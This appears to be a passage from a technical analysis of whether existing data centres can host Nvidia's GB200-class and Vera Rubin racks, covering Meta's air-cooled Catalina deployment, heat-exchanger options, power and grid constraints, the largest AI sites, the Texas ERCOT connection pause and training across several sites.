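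The disagreement matters less for the GB200 because both averages are far below the power it needs. AFCOM's average is about a fifth of that power, and the Uptime Institute's is about a twelfth. Kleyman, who presents the 27 kW figure as a sign of rapid progress, also writes that many facilities were never designed for 100 kW racks.

### What the shipments imply

Rack shipments provide a check that doesn't depend on who answers a survey. Every operating rack sits in a position that can support it, so the number of racks delivered gives a rough minimum for existing capacity.

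The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that Nvidia's suppliers would ship 27,300 GB200 and GB300 racks in 2025, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025). At 132 kW each, these racks would need 3.6 gigawatts (GW), or 4.1 GW with Nvidia's allowance for networks and storage. In November 2025, suppliers made about 5,500 GB200 racks, which need over 700 MW. Powering them would take 250 halls like the one in the 3 MW example.

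For 2026, the bank forecast 70,000 to 80,000 racks, or another 9.2 to 10.6 GW. The power estimate is probably too low, because some of these racks are Vera Rubin machines with a TDP of up to 227 kW. Those have begun to ship in quantity, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports nearly $20 billion of revenue from them in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. TrendForce still expected the GB300 to be Nvidia's main rack for 2026 as a whole.

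Morgan Stanley published these figures in December 2025, so the 2025 figure was still an estimate, though the year was almost over, and the 2026 figure was a forecast. The figures also count delivered racks, some of which may wait months for power or cooling. But buyers are unlikely to keep ordering tens of thousands of racks they have nowhere to install, so most of the capacity must exist or be close to completion.

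The research organisation Epoch AI provides a second check on Morgan Stanley's count of 27,300 racks. It estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW. Epoch multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. The same method gives 5.9 GW for the racks, which contain nearly 2 million GPUs at 1,200 W each. Using 150 kW per rack and a PUE of 1.3 instead gives 5.3 GW. Both figures fit easily within Epoch's total, but the two sources aren't fully independent because Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* database relies partly on analysts' estimates.

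On these numbers, GB200-class racks accounted for about a fifth of the power that AI chips needed at the end of 2025. The rest went to chips from Google, Amazon and AMD and to other Nvidia systems, many of them in air-cooled servers. A very large AI data centre could therefore have no positions suitable for a GB200 rack.

The shipments rule out the claim that almost nowhere can run these machines. It could still be true that few sites can, because a small number of large sites can hold many racks. Meta's 150 MW site has as many GPUs as about 1,150 standard racks, so twenty-four sites of that size could hold everything shipped in 2025. The shipments also don't show that older buildings could take the racks, since many may have gone to halls that didn't exist when Nvidia announced the GB200 in 2024.

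TrendForce estimates that five large North American cloud companies bought about 70% of the racks in 2025 and will buy 60% in 2026, according to *TrendForce：輝達AI機櫃世代交替 2027年NVL72產值突破7100億美元*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). Nvidia's accounts show that the largest cloud companies provided $60.1 billion, or 56%, of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026.

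This left about 8,200 of the 2025 racks for all other buyers. If each of their sites took one row of eight, the racks would have reached about a thousand sites. The real number is probably far smaller, because specialised AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave buy in bulk. But having few buyers doesn't necessarily mean the racks are in few buildings, because cloud companies also rent halls, and some of their racks may be in other owners' data centres.

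## Fitting the racks into halls built for air cooling

Meta runs about 83,000 GB200 GPUs in halls that have no building-wide liquid cooling, so a survey that treated such cooling as a requirement would have wrongly excluded them. Ardestani and colleagues describe the site as one of the company's traditional data centres. It has five buildings of around 30 MW each, with four data halls per building and three main switchboards per hall. Meta used to plan for 2.5 MW of IT load per switchboard, or 150 MW across the site's 60 switchboards. For the GB200 cluster, it raised this to 2.7 MW per switchboard, which probably explains the 8% of extra IT power in its budget.

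### Two compute racks and four cooling cabinets

Catalina is Meta's version of the GB200 NVL72. Its two racks hold 36 GPUs each, and cables between their switch trays join them into one group of 72. Two liquid-to-air units stand beside each rack. Their pumps push coolant through the cold plates, and their fans blow the hall's air through a heat exchanger, so the building only has to supply cool air and remove hot air, as before. Data Center Frontier's *Meta Plans Shift to Liquid Cooling for its Data Center Infrastructure* describes an earlier form of this design, which predates the GB200 and needed neither a raised floor nor water pipes from outside.

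Ardestani and colleagues write that Meta split the rack mainly to increase network bandwidth, rather than to fit the hall. They expected the site to become part of a 1 GW cluster and wanted 100 gigabytes per second between racks for each GPU, twice as much as in Nvidia's reference design. A Grace CPU doesn't have enough connections to serve two GPUs at that rate, so Meta gave every GPU its own CPU. Each tray therefore holds two GPUs instead of four, and 72 GPUs need 36 trays, which is too many for one cabinet.

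The split does make the power supply easier. *Meta's Catalina Platform (NVL72)* (Arnold and Bowman, 2025) gives 93.5 kW as the limit for Meta's rack, a limit that Meta reached only with a new version of the rack that has a stronger bus bar. A full GB200 NVL72 at 132 kW would exceed that limit, but half of one stays below it. Each panel that feeds the racks can supply 197.5 kW. That is enough for four of Meta's racks, since Meta reserves 49.2 kW for each, or 196.8 kW in total. The same panel could feed only one standard rack at 132 kW, which would leave a third of its capacity unused.

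The arrangement takes a lot of floor space. The site needs about 2,300 compute racks and 4,600 cooling cabinets, while 1,150 standard racks cooled by building water would hold the same number of GPUs. If every rack and cabinet had the footprint of Supermicro's GB200 rack, the 6,900 units would cover 4,400 square metres, compared with 740 for the standard racks, before counting aisles, network racks or CDUs.

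| Arrangement | Cabinet positions for 72 GPUs | Average power per position |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's air-cooled racks of 16 H100s | 4.5 | 17.7 kW |
| Meta's GB200 racks with liquid-to-air units | 6 | about 17 kW |
| GB200 NVL72 on building water | 1, plus a share of a CDU | 132 kW |

Compared with the previous generation of GPUs, however, Meta loses almost no space. Its planners calculated that the same 150 MW could support 108,000 H100s, which would fill 6,750 cabinets. The cooling cabinets spread the heat of the GB200s over enough floor to bring the average back to about 17 kW per position, a density that Meta already knew how to cool with air. That is probably why the scheme works in these halls, and it may not work in halls designed for 5 kW.

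Lockwood criticises Catalina as the result of trying to "cheap out on datacenter infrastructure", and says a hall with building water could fit the six cabinets into one. That is a little unfair, because Catalina has twice as many CPUs and NVLink switches as the standard rack and would need two cabinets even with water. But two thirds of Meta's cabinets do no computing, and their pumps and fans use about 1.6 kW for each compute rack, or 3.7 MW across the site. That would power another 2,000 GPUs at 1.8 kW each.

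Liquid cooling also brings a risk of leaks that these halls did not have before. Arnold and Bowman describe leak sensors at the cold plates, in the trays, in the rack and on the floor, with a controller in each rack that responds to them. The controller only reports a small leak at a cold plate. For a larger leak in a tray, it stops the coolant and puts the equipment on standby, and for one in the rack's pipes, it also cuts the power.

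### Fewer watts per GPU, more GPUs

Meta had the floor and a way to cool the racks, so electricity set the size of the cluster. Ardestani and colleagues treat this as a problem of choosing one number, the power limit p for each GPU, to maximise

cluster throughput = N(p) × f(p)

where N(p) is the number of GPUs that fit within the site's power and f(p) is the training performance of one GPU at that limit. Lowering p makes each GPU slower but leaves power for more of them. N(p) equals the site's IT power divided by g(p), the total power that each GPU brings with it. This includes p itself, the GPU's share of the other parts in the rack and its share of the network. The best p is therefore the one that gives the highest f(p) ÷ g(p), or performance per watt for the whole site.

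The planners also applied a factor of about 0.9 because parts rarely peak together. Their printed formula divides by this factor, which would increase the power reservation, but their rack budget multiplies by it. The division looks like a mistake, but it doesn't change the best value of p because it scales every option equally.

The table gives their projections for a fixed amount of power, relative to GPUs running at the full 1,200 W. The third column can be calculated from the other two.

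| Power limit per GPU | Performance per GPU | GPUs that fit (calculated) | Cluster throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | 115% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | 120% | 106% |

Although a GPU on its own is more efficient at 900 W, the site as a whole is more efficient at 1,000 W. Every additional GPU needs its own CPU, network cards and switch capacity, and the plan budgets the same power for these at either setting.

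Meta settled on a limit of 960 W per GPU, 80% of the 1,200 W maximum. At that limit, the plan reserves 49.6 kW per rack (slightly more than the 49.2 kW in the parts list) and fits about 86,000 GPUs on the site. At 1,200 W, a rack needs 56.2 kW and only about 74,000 GPUs fit. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that the lower limit raises total throughput by around 11%. Other constraints, such as the number of ports on the network switches, held the cluster to about 83,000 GPUs, for which the same arithmetic gives a gain of roughly 8%.

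These throughput figures are all projections. Operators have to plan such a site 6 to 12 months before the GPUs are generally available, so Meta's engineers simulated how a full training job would respond to different power limits. Meta never built the version with 74,000 GPUs, so that comparison will remain hypothetical. Tests on GB200s support the shape of the curve. Memory bandwidth was the same at 1,000 W as at 1,200 W but fell by 15% at 800 W, and matrix calculations that do little arithmetic per byte of data ran no slower with less power.

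After installation, Meta ran a benchmark language model and sampled a rack's power every three seconds. The rack's typical draw matched its budget at a limit of 1,020 W per GPU, so the engineers raised the limit from 960 W to that level. They report a 2 to 3% performance gain. The power measurements show that the original plan was somewhat cautious.

### Power that the layout strands

Meta could not use all of the site's electricity, because some switchboards end up nearly full while others have spare capacity. The load is uneven because GPU racks, cooling cabinets, network racks and storage have different power needs, and their positions also depend on space, cabling and cooling.

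On paper, the average switchboard has about 160 kW left after Meta subtracts its reservations for everything downstream, or 9.6 MW across 60 switchboards. But 13% of the switchboards have less than 50 kW left, and they limit the whole cluster because all GPUs in a large training job wait for the slowest one. Raising the power limit only where there is room would therefore achieve little. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that the imbalance strands 5 to 10% of the site's power. They calculated this from equipment ratings and planned loads, not from metered use.

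Moving the racks would fix much of it, but Meta considers this impractical for the GPU racks because technicians would have to re-lay the optical fibres. It can still move storage and ordinary servers away from the fullest switchboards. Software that slows GPUs when a switchboard or panel nears its power limit lets Meta use some of the remaining capacity, which raises throughput by about 2%. In one test, engineers cut a device's limit by 22% and started a heavy job on part of the equipment it powered. The software lowered the average power of less important jobs by about 7% and kept them slowed for six minutes after a one-minute surge.

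A new site can have this problem too, but it is harder to avoid in an old hall because the switchboards and panels are already in place. The new racks also add load in much larger steps, and a panel needs enough spare capacity for a whole 132 kW rack.

### Cooling a full rack with room air

Microsoft has installed the standard rack without splitting it. *Reimagining AI at scale* (Waqar, 2025), by the head of Microsoft's cloud hardware engineering, describes GB300 NVL72 racks with up to about 136 kW of IT load. In the company's air-cooled data centres, a heat exchanger unit releases the rack's heat into the room, and where a building has chilled water, the same rack connects to it directly. Microsoft (2024) had published the principles of these units, which use the cold air that older halls supply for ordinary servers.

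Microsoft's deployment is a more direct counterexample than Meta's to the claim that existing halls can't host a GB200-class rack, because Meta's halls never had to feed or cool 132 kW in one cabinet. The evidence for it is much thinner, though. Waqar mentions thousands of GB300 racks but doesn't say how many are in air-cooled halls, and he gives no measurements from a working site. Microsoft's choice does run counter to the early expectation in TechPowerUp (2024) that large cloud companies would prefer custom systems to the denser NVL72, which the article linked to the power and heat limits of Microsoft's buildings.

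The heat exchanger is two floor tiles wide, so a rack with its own exchanger takes up about three positions, half as many as in Meta's arrangement. The load averages about 45 kW per position. With a 15 °C rise in air temperature, removing 136 kW takes 7.5 cubic metres of air per second, as much as 27 racks of 5 kW each. The heat exchanger solves the problem of cooling the chips, but the hall still has to deliver that air to one spot.

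Amazon's cloud business, AWS, developed the In-Row Heat Exchanger for machines like the GB200 NVL72. According to TechRadar, it fits among AWS's racks without changes to the existing infrastructure. Dave Brown, an AWS vice-president, said the other liquid cooling systems AWS had considered would take too much floor space, require major building work or use far more water. insideHPC's *AWS Announces AI Servers with NVIDIA Blackwell* (2025) reports that AWS offers its GB200 servers with liquid cooling in new and existing data centres. AWS has disclosed less than Microsoft about how much heat each exchanger removes.

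*Introducing Brazos* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2026) describes Google's smaller version, which has three cooling modules, with a combined capacity of 60 kW, in a cabinet beside the computers. That is about half the heat a GB200 NVL72 sends into its coolant, but enough for one of Meta's 36-GPU racks. Brazos suits halls that already have enough power and air handling, and operators can add it one rack at a time.

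| Liquid-to-air unit | Capacity | What it could cool |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Brazos | 60 kW | One 36-GPU rack like Meta's |
| Supermicro's two options | 180 or 240 kW | One or two GB200 NVL72 racks |
| Microsoft's unit for GB300 | about 136 kW | One GB300 NVL72 |
| Microsoft's next unit | over 240 kW | One Vera Rubin NVL72 |

The entry for Supermicro is based on 115 kW of liquid-cooled load per GB200 rack. But the cooling company CoolIT claims, according to ServeTheHome, that a 240 kW unit can handle up to four GB200 NVL72 racks. That would leave 60 kW per rack, which only makes sense for racks with 36 GPUs.

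### Bringing water to a working hall

Installing a water loop is the more thorough conversion. If the water warms by 10 °C, the loop for one row of eight GB200 racks has to carry about 1,320 litres per minute. At a flow speed of 2 metres per second, this requires a supply pipe and a return pipe, each with an inside diameter of about 12 cm. Workers have to fit the pipes around existing cables and ducts, often above or below servers that are still running. The owner also needs CDUs, outdoor coolers and the electrical supply for both.

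Data Center Dynamics reports that many facilities have no chilled-water system to extend and rely on large economisers, which cool the hall with outdoor air. To host these racks, their owners would have to build the whole cooling plant.

The companies with the most experience are vague about the cost. Padilla and Iyengar write of "extensive amounts of capital and time" and say that facility updates can take months. *Next Generation HXU* (andy_reg, 2025), on Microsoft's infrastructure blog, calls full retrofits costly and disruptive. Neither post gives a price. Both introduce an alternative to the water loop, so their writers have a reason to stress the loop's drawbacks, but nothing about the retrofit work suggests that they are wrong.

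The benefit is lower cooling energy. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) compares liquid cooling with air cooling that uses chillers and, when the weather allows, free cooling from outside. Liquid systems use 33 to 56% less cooling energy with evaporative coolers and 25 to 50% less with dry coolers, depending on climate and water temperature. Meta set aside 300 kW per switchboard for cooling and other mechanical equipment. Halving that with a water loop would free 9 MW across the site, enough for about 5,000 more GPUs. This estimate is optimistic because the owner must reserve enough power for the hottest day, when the saving may be smaller.

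Delay can easily cost more than inefficient cooling. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) puts the capital cost of Meta's site in New Albany, Ohio, at $17.8 billion for 471 MW of IT power, or about $38 million per megawatt, most of which must be for the computers. At that rate, a 150 MW site would cost $5.7 billion. If the equipment is useful for five years, each idle month wastes about $95 million. A company that already has the GPUs may sensibly accept an extra 3.7 MW of fan and pump power to avoid waiting a few months for plumbing.

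Developing new cooling equipment also takes time. Amazon says AWS needed four months to take its liquid cooling system from a whiteboard design to a prototype, then 11 months to deliver the first production unit. AWS only has to do this development once, whereas a water loop has to be built in every hall.

### Air-cooled servers, factories and cryptocurrency mines

An owner can also avoid liquid cooling by buying air-cooled eight-GPU Blackwell servers. AWS offers air-cooled B200 servers alongside its liquid-cooled GB200 systems. A 3 MW hall could power about 200 of the later B300 servers at 14.5 kW each, or some 1,600 GPUs before allowing for network equipment, compared with 1,440 GPUs in 20 GB200 racks. A hall with 600 positions has plenty of floor space for these servers, although each occupied position needs about three times its original 5 kW.

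Air-cooled servers are bulkier. Meta (2026) estimates that cooling its newest AI servers with air would take nearly double the tray size, and Parker mentions a system that shrank from six rack units to two with full liquid cooling. The extra size hardly matters in an old hall with empty floor space. The bigger drawback is losing the fast connection among 72 GPUs, and how much this matters depends on the model and on how engineers divide the work. For many smaller jobs, the air-cooled servers are probably the sensible purchase.

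Old factories and cryptocurrency mines mainly offer a building shell and a grid connection. The AI company xAI set up its Memphis site in a former appliance factory, and according to SemiAnalysis (2025), the speed of that project inspired Meta to change its own building strategy. A factory usually has strong floors, high ceilings and no tenants' servers to protect. But it has no UPS, busways or cooling for computers, so the owner must in effect build a new data centre inside it.

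A cryptocurrency mine already runs dense computing equipment, usually with air cooling, and may have a very large grid connection. But miners can switch off when power is short or expensive, so their sites often lack the backup power, cooling plant and network links that a training cluster needs. Someone who buys a mine to convert it avoids the wait for a grid connection but has to replace much of the rest of the site.

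### What Meta started with

Meta measured its racks under real loads, so its site is good evidence that a hall without a water loop can run GB200 GPUs at scale. Other owners can copy the approach only if they start from a similar position.

Each of Meta's five buildings has around 30 MW, and only 24% of respondents to the Uptime Institute's survey had that much at their whole site. Meta's halls also supported much more power per rack than ordinary ones. Meta describes air-cooled racks of 16 H100s in Altoona, Iowa, which draw more than three times as much as a typical 5 kW rack. Converge Digest reports that Meta repurposed five production data centres to supply power and networking for AI. Meta could decide on its own to clear a building, which a colocation provider with fifty tenants in one hall can't do.

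Meta also designed the racks, circuit boards, leak controllers and network. In-house design matters less than it did, because smaller owners can now buy liquid-to-air units from several suppliers.

In a hall designed for 5 kW per rack, one of Meta's six-cabinet groups would give off as much heat as 20 ordinary racks. If the owner left 14 neighbouring positions empty, the hall's total cooling would be sufficient. Air would still have to reach the six cabinets at more than three times the usual rate, and electricians would have to install new circuits for the two compute racks, but this conversion would be far smaller than installing a water loop.

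According to Arnold and Bowman, Meta reserves liquid-to-air units for its existing traditional halls and plans to build liquid cooling into new ones. SemiAnalysis reports that Meta dropped its decade-old building design for one better suited to AI, then turned to tents a year later because they were faster to build. Epoch AI says the New Albany site combines tents, rented data centres and traditional buildings.

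### Vera Rubin racks in an adapted hall

A hall adapted for GB200 racks won't automatically take their successor, which has a TDP of 227 kW. Nvidia says the racks in its Vera Rubin family share the same power, cooling and mechanical envelopes with one another. This helps anyone planning a new hall for the whole family, but it doesn't guarantee that those racks can replace GB200 racks in an existing hall.

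In Meta's halls, power would be the first obstacle. One panel supplies at most 197.5 kW, which isn't enough for a single Vera Rubin NVL72 in its highest-performance setting. In its efficient setting, the machine would draw an estimated 190 kW, which a panel could just supply if it powered nothing else. Splitting the machine in two, as Meta did with the GB200, would give about 114 kW per rack, still above the 93.5 kW limit of Meta's cabinet. Meta would need new racks, probably new circuits, and possibly new panels.

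Cooling looks more manageable. Microsoft's next heat exchanger unit can remove more than 240 kW per rack and is no wider than the current one. Vera Rubin racks need no cool air themselves, but the unit still releases all their heat into the room. To remove 227 kW with air that warms by 15 °C, it needs 12.5 cubic metres of air per second, two thirds more than a GB300 rack needs. The owner can get that air by leaving more of the floor empty.

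The equipment around the GPU racks may need liquid cooling too. In the GB200 generation, many air-cooled halls could at least take the storage and network racks. Nvidia's full Vera Rubin system has 40 racks, of which only 16 hold GPUs, and the others include liquid-cooled CPU racks. A buyer who wants those CPU racks needs more liquid cooling than the GPU racks alone require.

Converting a hall cannot raise the site's total power, which limits how many racks it can run. Meta's plan leaves about 118 MW for the GPU racks, enough for 520 Vera Rubin racks at 227 kW each. Those racks would hold 37,500 GPUs instead of 83,000, so the site would gain computing power only if each new GPU did more than 2.2 times the work of a GB200. Nvidia claims up to four times the training performance, so the exchange could well be worthwhile.

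A hall with a water loop is easier to reuse, even if its pipes can serve only about half as many of the new racks. Liquid-to-air cooling seems likely to reach its limit with the Kyber rack. If that rack does draw 600 kW, it would need three of Microsoft's new units, each rated at 240 kW, and more power than three of Meta's panels can supply.

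## Where frontier-scale training can be located

The argument that frontier-scale training must concentrate at a few new sites has four steps:

- Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of the newest accelerators (AI chips), all working on one job.
- These accelerators come in dense, liquid-cooled racks such as the GB200 NVL72.
- Few existing buildings can take such racks.
- Companies therefore have to put the machines in new or heavily rebuilt sites, wherever they can get enough power.

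The argument's weakest step is its claim about buildings, since Meta and Microsoft both run GB200-class machines in halls designed for air cooling. But its conclusion could still be largely right, because a training job of this size needs far more electricity than most existing data centres can supply.

### From one row to a gigawatt

NVIDIA allows 1.2 MW for a row of 576 GPUs, or 2.08 kW per GPU. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs needs 208 MW of IT load, and 1 GW of IT load can power 480,000 GPUs.

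The site needs more power than that to cover cooling and losses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for cloud giants such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators, unless there is better evidence for a particular site. The table uses both values.

| GPUs | Racks | IT load | Site power at PUE 1.2 | Site power at PUE 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
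| 576 | 8 | 1.2 MW | 1.4 MW | 1.7 MW |
| 10,000 | 139 | 21 MW | 25 MW | 29 MW |
| 100,000 | 1,389 | 208 MW | 250 MW | 292 MW |
| 480,000 | 6,667 | 1,000 MW | 1,200 MW | 1,400 MW |

Companies often announce a site's power without specifying whether they mean its total draw or only the power for its computers. If a "1 GW site" draws 1 GW in total and has a PUE of 1.3, its computers get 769 MW, enough for about 369,000 GPUs instead of the 480,000 that the full 1 GW could run.

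Estimates for two working sites are close to Nvidia's allowance. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts about 50,000 GB200 GPUs in a building with 103 MW of IT power, or 2.06 kW per GPU. For Colossus 2 in Memphis, the owner's stock-market filing gives 210 MW for the first 110,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets that figure as covering only the servers and estimates 239 MW with the other equipment, or 2.2 kW per GPU.

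The number of GPUs determines whether the limit is the rack position or the whole site. A university that wants one row needs 1.2 MW, which many sites have, so its main problem is getting that much power and cooling to eight rack positions. A company that wants 100,000 GPUs needs 174 such rows. A 30 MW site, larger than most in the Uptime Institute's survey, could power only about 14,400 GPUs, even if its owner rewired every position and removed all other computers.

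Meta's converted site is unusually large at 150 MW, and its roughly 83,000 GPUs put it at frontier scale, but the largest sites have grown quickly since Meta planned it. Epoch AI compares sites in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 GPUs that would provide the same computing power, and counts each GB200 GPU as about 2.5. Meta's GPUs are therefore equivalent to roughly 210,000 H100s, slightly more than the largest known site had in February 2025. According to Epoch, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Colossus 2 now has about seven times as much computing power as Meta's converted site. The owner of an old hall can replace its racks every few years but would find it much harder to double the site's power every seven months.

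### Chips from other makers

Some frontier developers don't need Nvidia's dense racks. Google trains on its own TPU chips. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which the AI company Anthropic uses, runs on Amazon's own Trainium2 chips and has 1,037 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* notes that the campus, like many Amazon data centres, has no external cooling plant. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* reports that the site uses outside air for cooling as far as possible. This suggests that its racks are much less dense than a GB200 NVL72, although neither source gives the power per rack.

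Rack density does not seem to explain why frontier-scale training is concentrated at large sites. Amazon's racks at New Carlisle are less demanding than GB200-class racks, yet Amazon built one of the largest AI campuses in the world there instead of spreading them over ordinary data centres. It probably did so because it needed about a gigawatt of power and wanted the chips close together, and both reasons apply whatever the density of the racks.

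The choice of chip also changes how much power a job needs. Epoch estimates that New Carlisle has about 790 H100 equivalents per megawatt, while Abilene has about 1,240. A developer that chooses Trainium2 to avoid dense racks would need over 50% more electricity for the same computing power. Part of that gap is due to the chips' age rather than their cooling, since Trainium2 is not Amazon's newest design. Still, a company with a fixed grid connection has a strong reason to buy the most efficient chips, even if it must rebuild its halls to house them.

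### The largest sites

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. The five largest account for 28% of that power. Most of the 99 are in the United States, with 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. The table describes four large sites that use Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

| Site | IT power | Buildings | Electricity | Advantage of the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
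| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | An existing building, since extended | Gas turbines and batteries | A ready shell, and a state border nearby |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Eight new buildings | Grid and on-site gas | A substation from 2022 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | New, two storeys | Utility grid | Reliable grid power |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW | New | Grid, with a solar contract | Room to grow, and a grid operator that planned for it |

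These are estimates, and Epoch says about 80% of its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They also change quickly. Epoch's ranking of 6 November 2026 still put New Carlisle first, with Colossus 2 at 946 MW. The difference between the two sites is well within the margin of error, so their order is uncertain.

Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. According to Cleanview, which tracks data centres and their power supply, the main building dates from 2023 and has about a million square feet of floor space. The company also has a former warehouse in Southaven, just across the border in Mississippi, where it installed gas turbines to power the site quickly. Epoch suggests it may have chosen Mississippi for faster approval. In September 2025 the site had 121 air-cooled chillers, which could support about 200 MW. Since then the company has added long rows of dry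 coolers, and Epoch expects the site to reach 1,531 MW in early 2027.

Abilene has a more conventional supply. Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner, developed the site for the AI company OpenAI, and Oracle owns the chips. The first two buildings could run on a 200 MW substation that was already there. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* describes the current supply as a mix of on-site gas and grid power, some of it from local wind farms. OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW but moved that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft then agreed with Crusoe to take 900 MW next door.

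Microsoft says in *Infinite scale* (2025) that it chose its Atlanta site for resilient utility power and gave the building two storeys to shorten the cables between GPUs, which reduces delays and cost. Neowin's *Microsoft reveals the architecture powering its new Azure AI superfactory* gives the design limits as about 140 kW per rack and 1.36 MW per row, comfortably enough for GB200 racks. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists the developer QTS as the builder and Microsoft as its tenant.

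Fairwater Wisconsin is the smallest of the four but could become the largest. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 2,263 MW by 2028, and the regional grid operator, MISO, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in the area in 2026. Lockwood links the site to a contract for 250 MW of solar generation. That averages perhaps 60 MW over day and night, so the site depends on the grid for most of its electricity.

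None of these companies chose a location because it had a suitable data hall. SpaceXAI reused large buildings, but it had to install the power supply and cooling itself, as it did at the old appliance factory that became Colossus 1.

### Construction time and grid time

Epoch's dates, which rely heavily on satellite images, show how long companies took to get the first large group of GPUs running. The figure for Colossus 1 comes from Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*.

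| Site | First stage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 100,000 GPUs in a disused factory | 122 days |
| Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB200 GPUs beside and in an existing building | About 8 months |
| Stargate Abilene | First building, about 50,000 GB200 GPUs | 16 months from land clearing |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | First building, 369 MW | 33 months from land clearing |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Wisconsin took longer, so this timeline describes only the fast projects. Reusing a building shell seems to save many months, but Abilene was fast partly because its builders worked around the clock. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* says thousands of people took 12 months to go from the start of vertical construction to working buildings.

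Cleanview reports waits of more than five years for a new grid connection in markets such as Virginia and PJM, the regional grid that includes Virginia. If those waits are typical, getting a connection takes two or three times as long as building a data centre from scratch. The months needed to convert a hall for denser racks matter little compared with that delay, unless the hall already has the power.

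Waiting for transformers and turbines can also delay a site. When Abilene's first building began operating in September 2025, the larger 1 GW substation was unfinished and only five of the ten gas turbines were in place. The substation looked nearly complete in January 2026, and the power plant in March. OpenAI could use its first 100,000 GPUs before this equipment was ready because the site had an older, smaller substation. At Colossus 2, the turbines went from partly connected to apparently working in about six weeks, but that excludes the time SpaceXAI needed to obtain them.

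On-site gas has become a common way to avoid the wait for a grid connection. Cleanview estimates that Stargate's developers are building 6.8 GW of their own generation. On-site generation gives a company more choice of location, but the company still needs a gas supply, turbines and permission to run them. Cleanview says SpaceXAI's turbines have drawn significant legal and regulatory scrutiny.

### The pause in Texas

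Texas, which has more of Epoch's sites than any other state, has shown that a government can quickly stop new grid connections. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to join the grid. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, responded the same day by pausing approvals to energise data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT also paused Batch Zero, its first group study of large new users.

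In September, Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres, as DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reported. The state resumed those permits in mid-November, but the pause on grid connections appears to have continued, although some news reports treated the freeze as over. As of 28 November, National Law Review found no public notice that ERCOT had lifted the pause.

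The audit was nearly complete by early December. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT planned to finish it by 10 December and present the findings to the state's utility commission on 17 December. The findings may not settle the matter, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office.

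The pause exempts sites under construction that already have approval to connect, sites that generate their own power and don't need the grid, and parts of Texas outside ERCOT's network, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). The pause doesn't seem to have stopped work at Abilene, where Oracle said on 10 September that six of the eight buildings had been delivered. The exemption for private generation gives developers another reason to build gas plants.

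A data centre of 75 MW with a PUE of 1.3 could power about 28,000 GB200 GPUs. The pause therefore affects the projects that matter most for frontier-scale training, but not a company that converts an existing 20 MW hall. This political decision has made older buildings with a working connection more valuable, regardless of what their racks can handle today.

The queue to connect to the Texas grid is a poor measure of what companies will build. In August it held more than 1,800 requests for over 474 GW, about five times the grid's record demand. In September, ERCOT, the grid operator, excluded 373 projects totalling 302 GW from Batch Zero and conditionally placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 GW in the top tier. Those 66.4 GW are still more than three times the total site power Epoch estimates for the 99 AI data centres it tracks.

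ERCOT must now check that each project is ready to build before studying how much electricity it may have. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) lists a lease, a property deed and permits as examples of proof. The check adds a step but could shorten the wait for serious projects if it removes enough speculative ones.

Opposition isn't limited to Texas. DCD also reported in September that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, had voted to pause new data-centre applications.

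### One job across several sites

If no single site has enough power, a company can try to train a model across several, as large companies already do. This is the best objection to the idea that all the accelerators must be in one place. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the Fairwater data centres as "a network of sites supporting that one job". *PowerScale* (2026) reports that Google spreads the training of its largest models over several campuses and metropolitan areas, and calls training across power-limited sites an emerging standard practice.

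The difficulty of splitting training between sites depends on how engineers divide the work. Tensor parallelism requires constant exchanges between GPUs, so it relies on the links inside a rack, which have delays of at most 250 nanoseconds. Light in an optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel the roughly 1,000 km between Wisconsin and Atlanta, at least 20,000 times as long. Engineers therefore have to keep the most frequent exchanges inside a rack, or at least inside one site.

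Data parallelism suits long distances better. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. As *Agora* (2026) explains, the copies synchronise their gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters, once per step. A delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters, but the amount of data does. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per gradient, each of two sites has to send the other 2 terabytes per step. That takes 16 seconds at 1 terabit per second and 1.6 seconds at 10. A training step lasts only about one to ten seconds, so a slow link could leave the GPUs idle most of the time.

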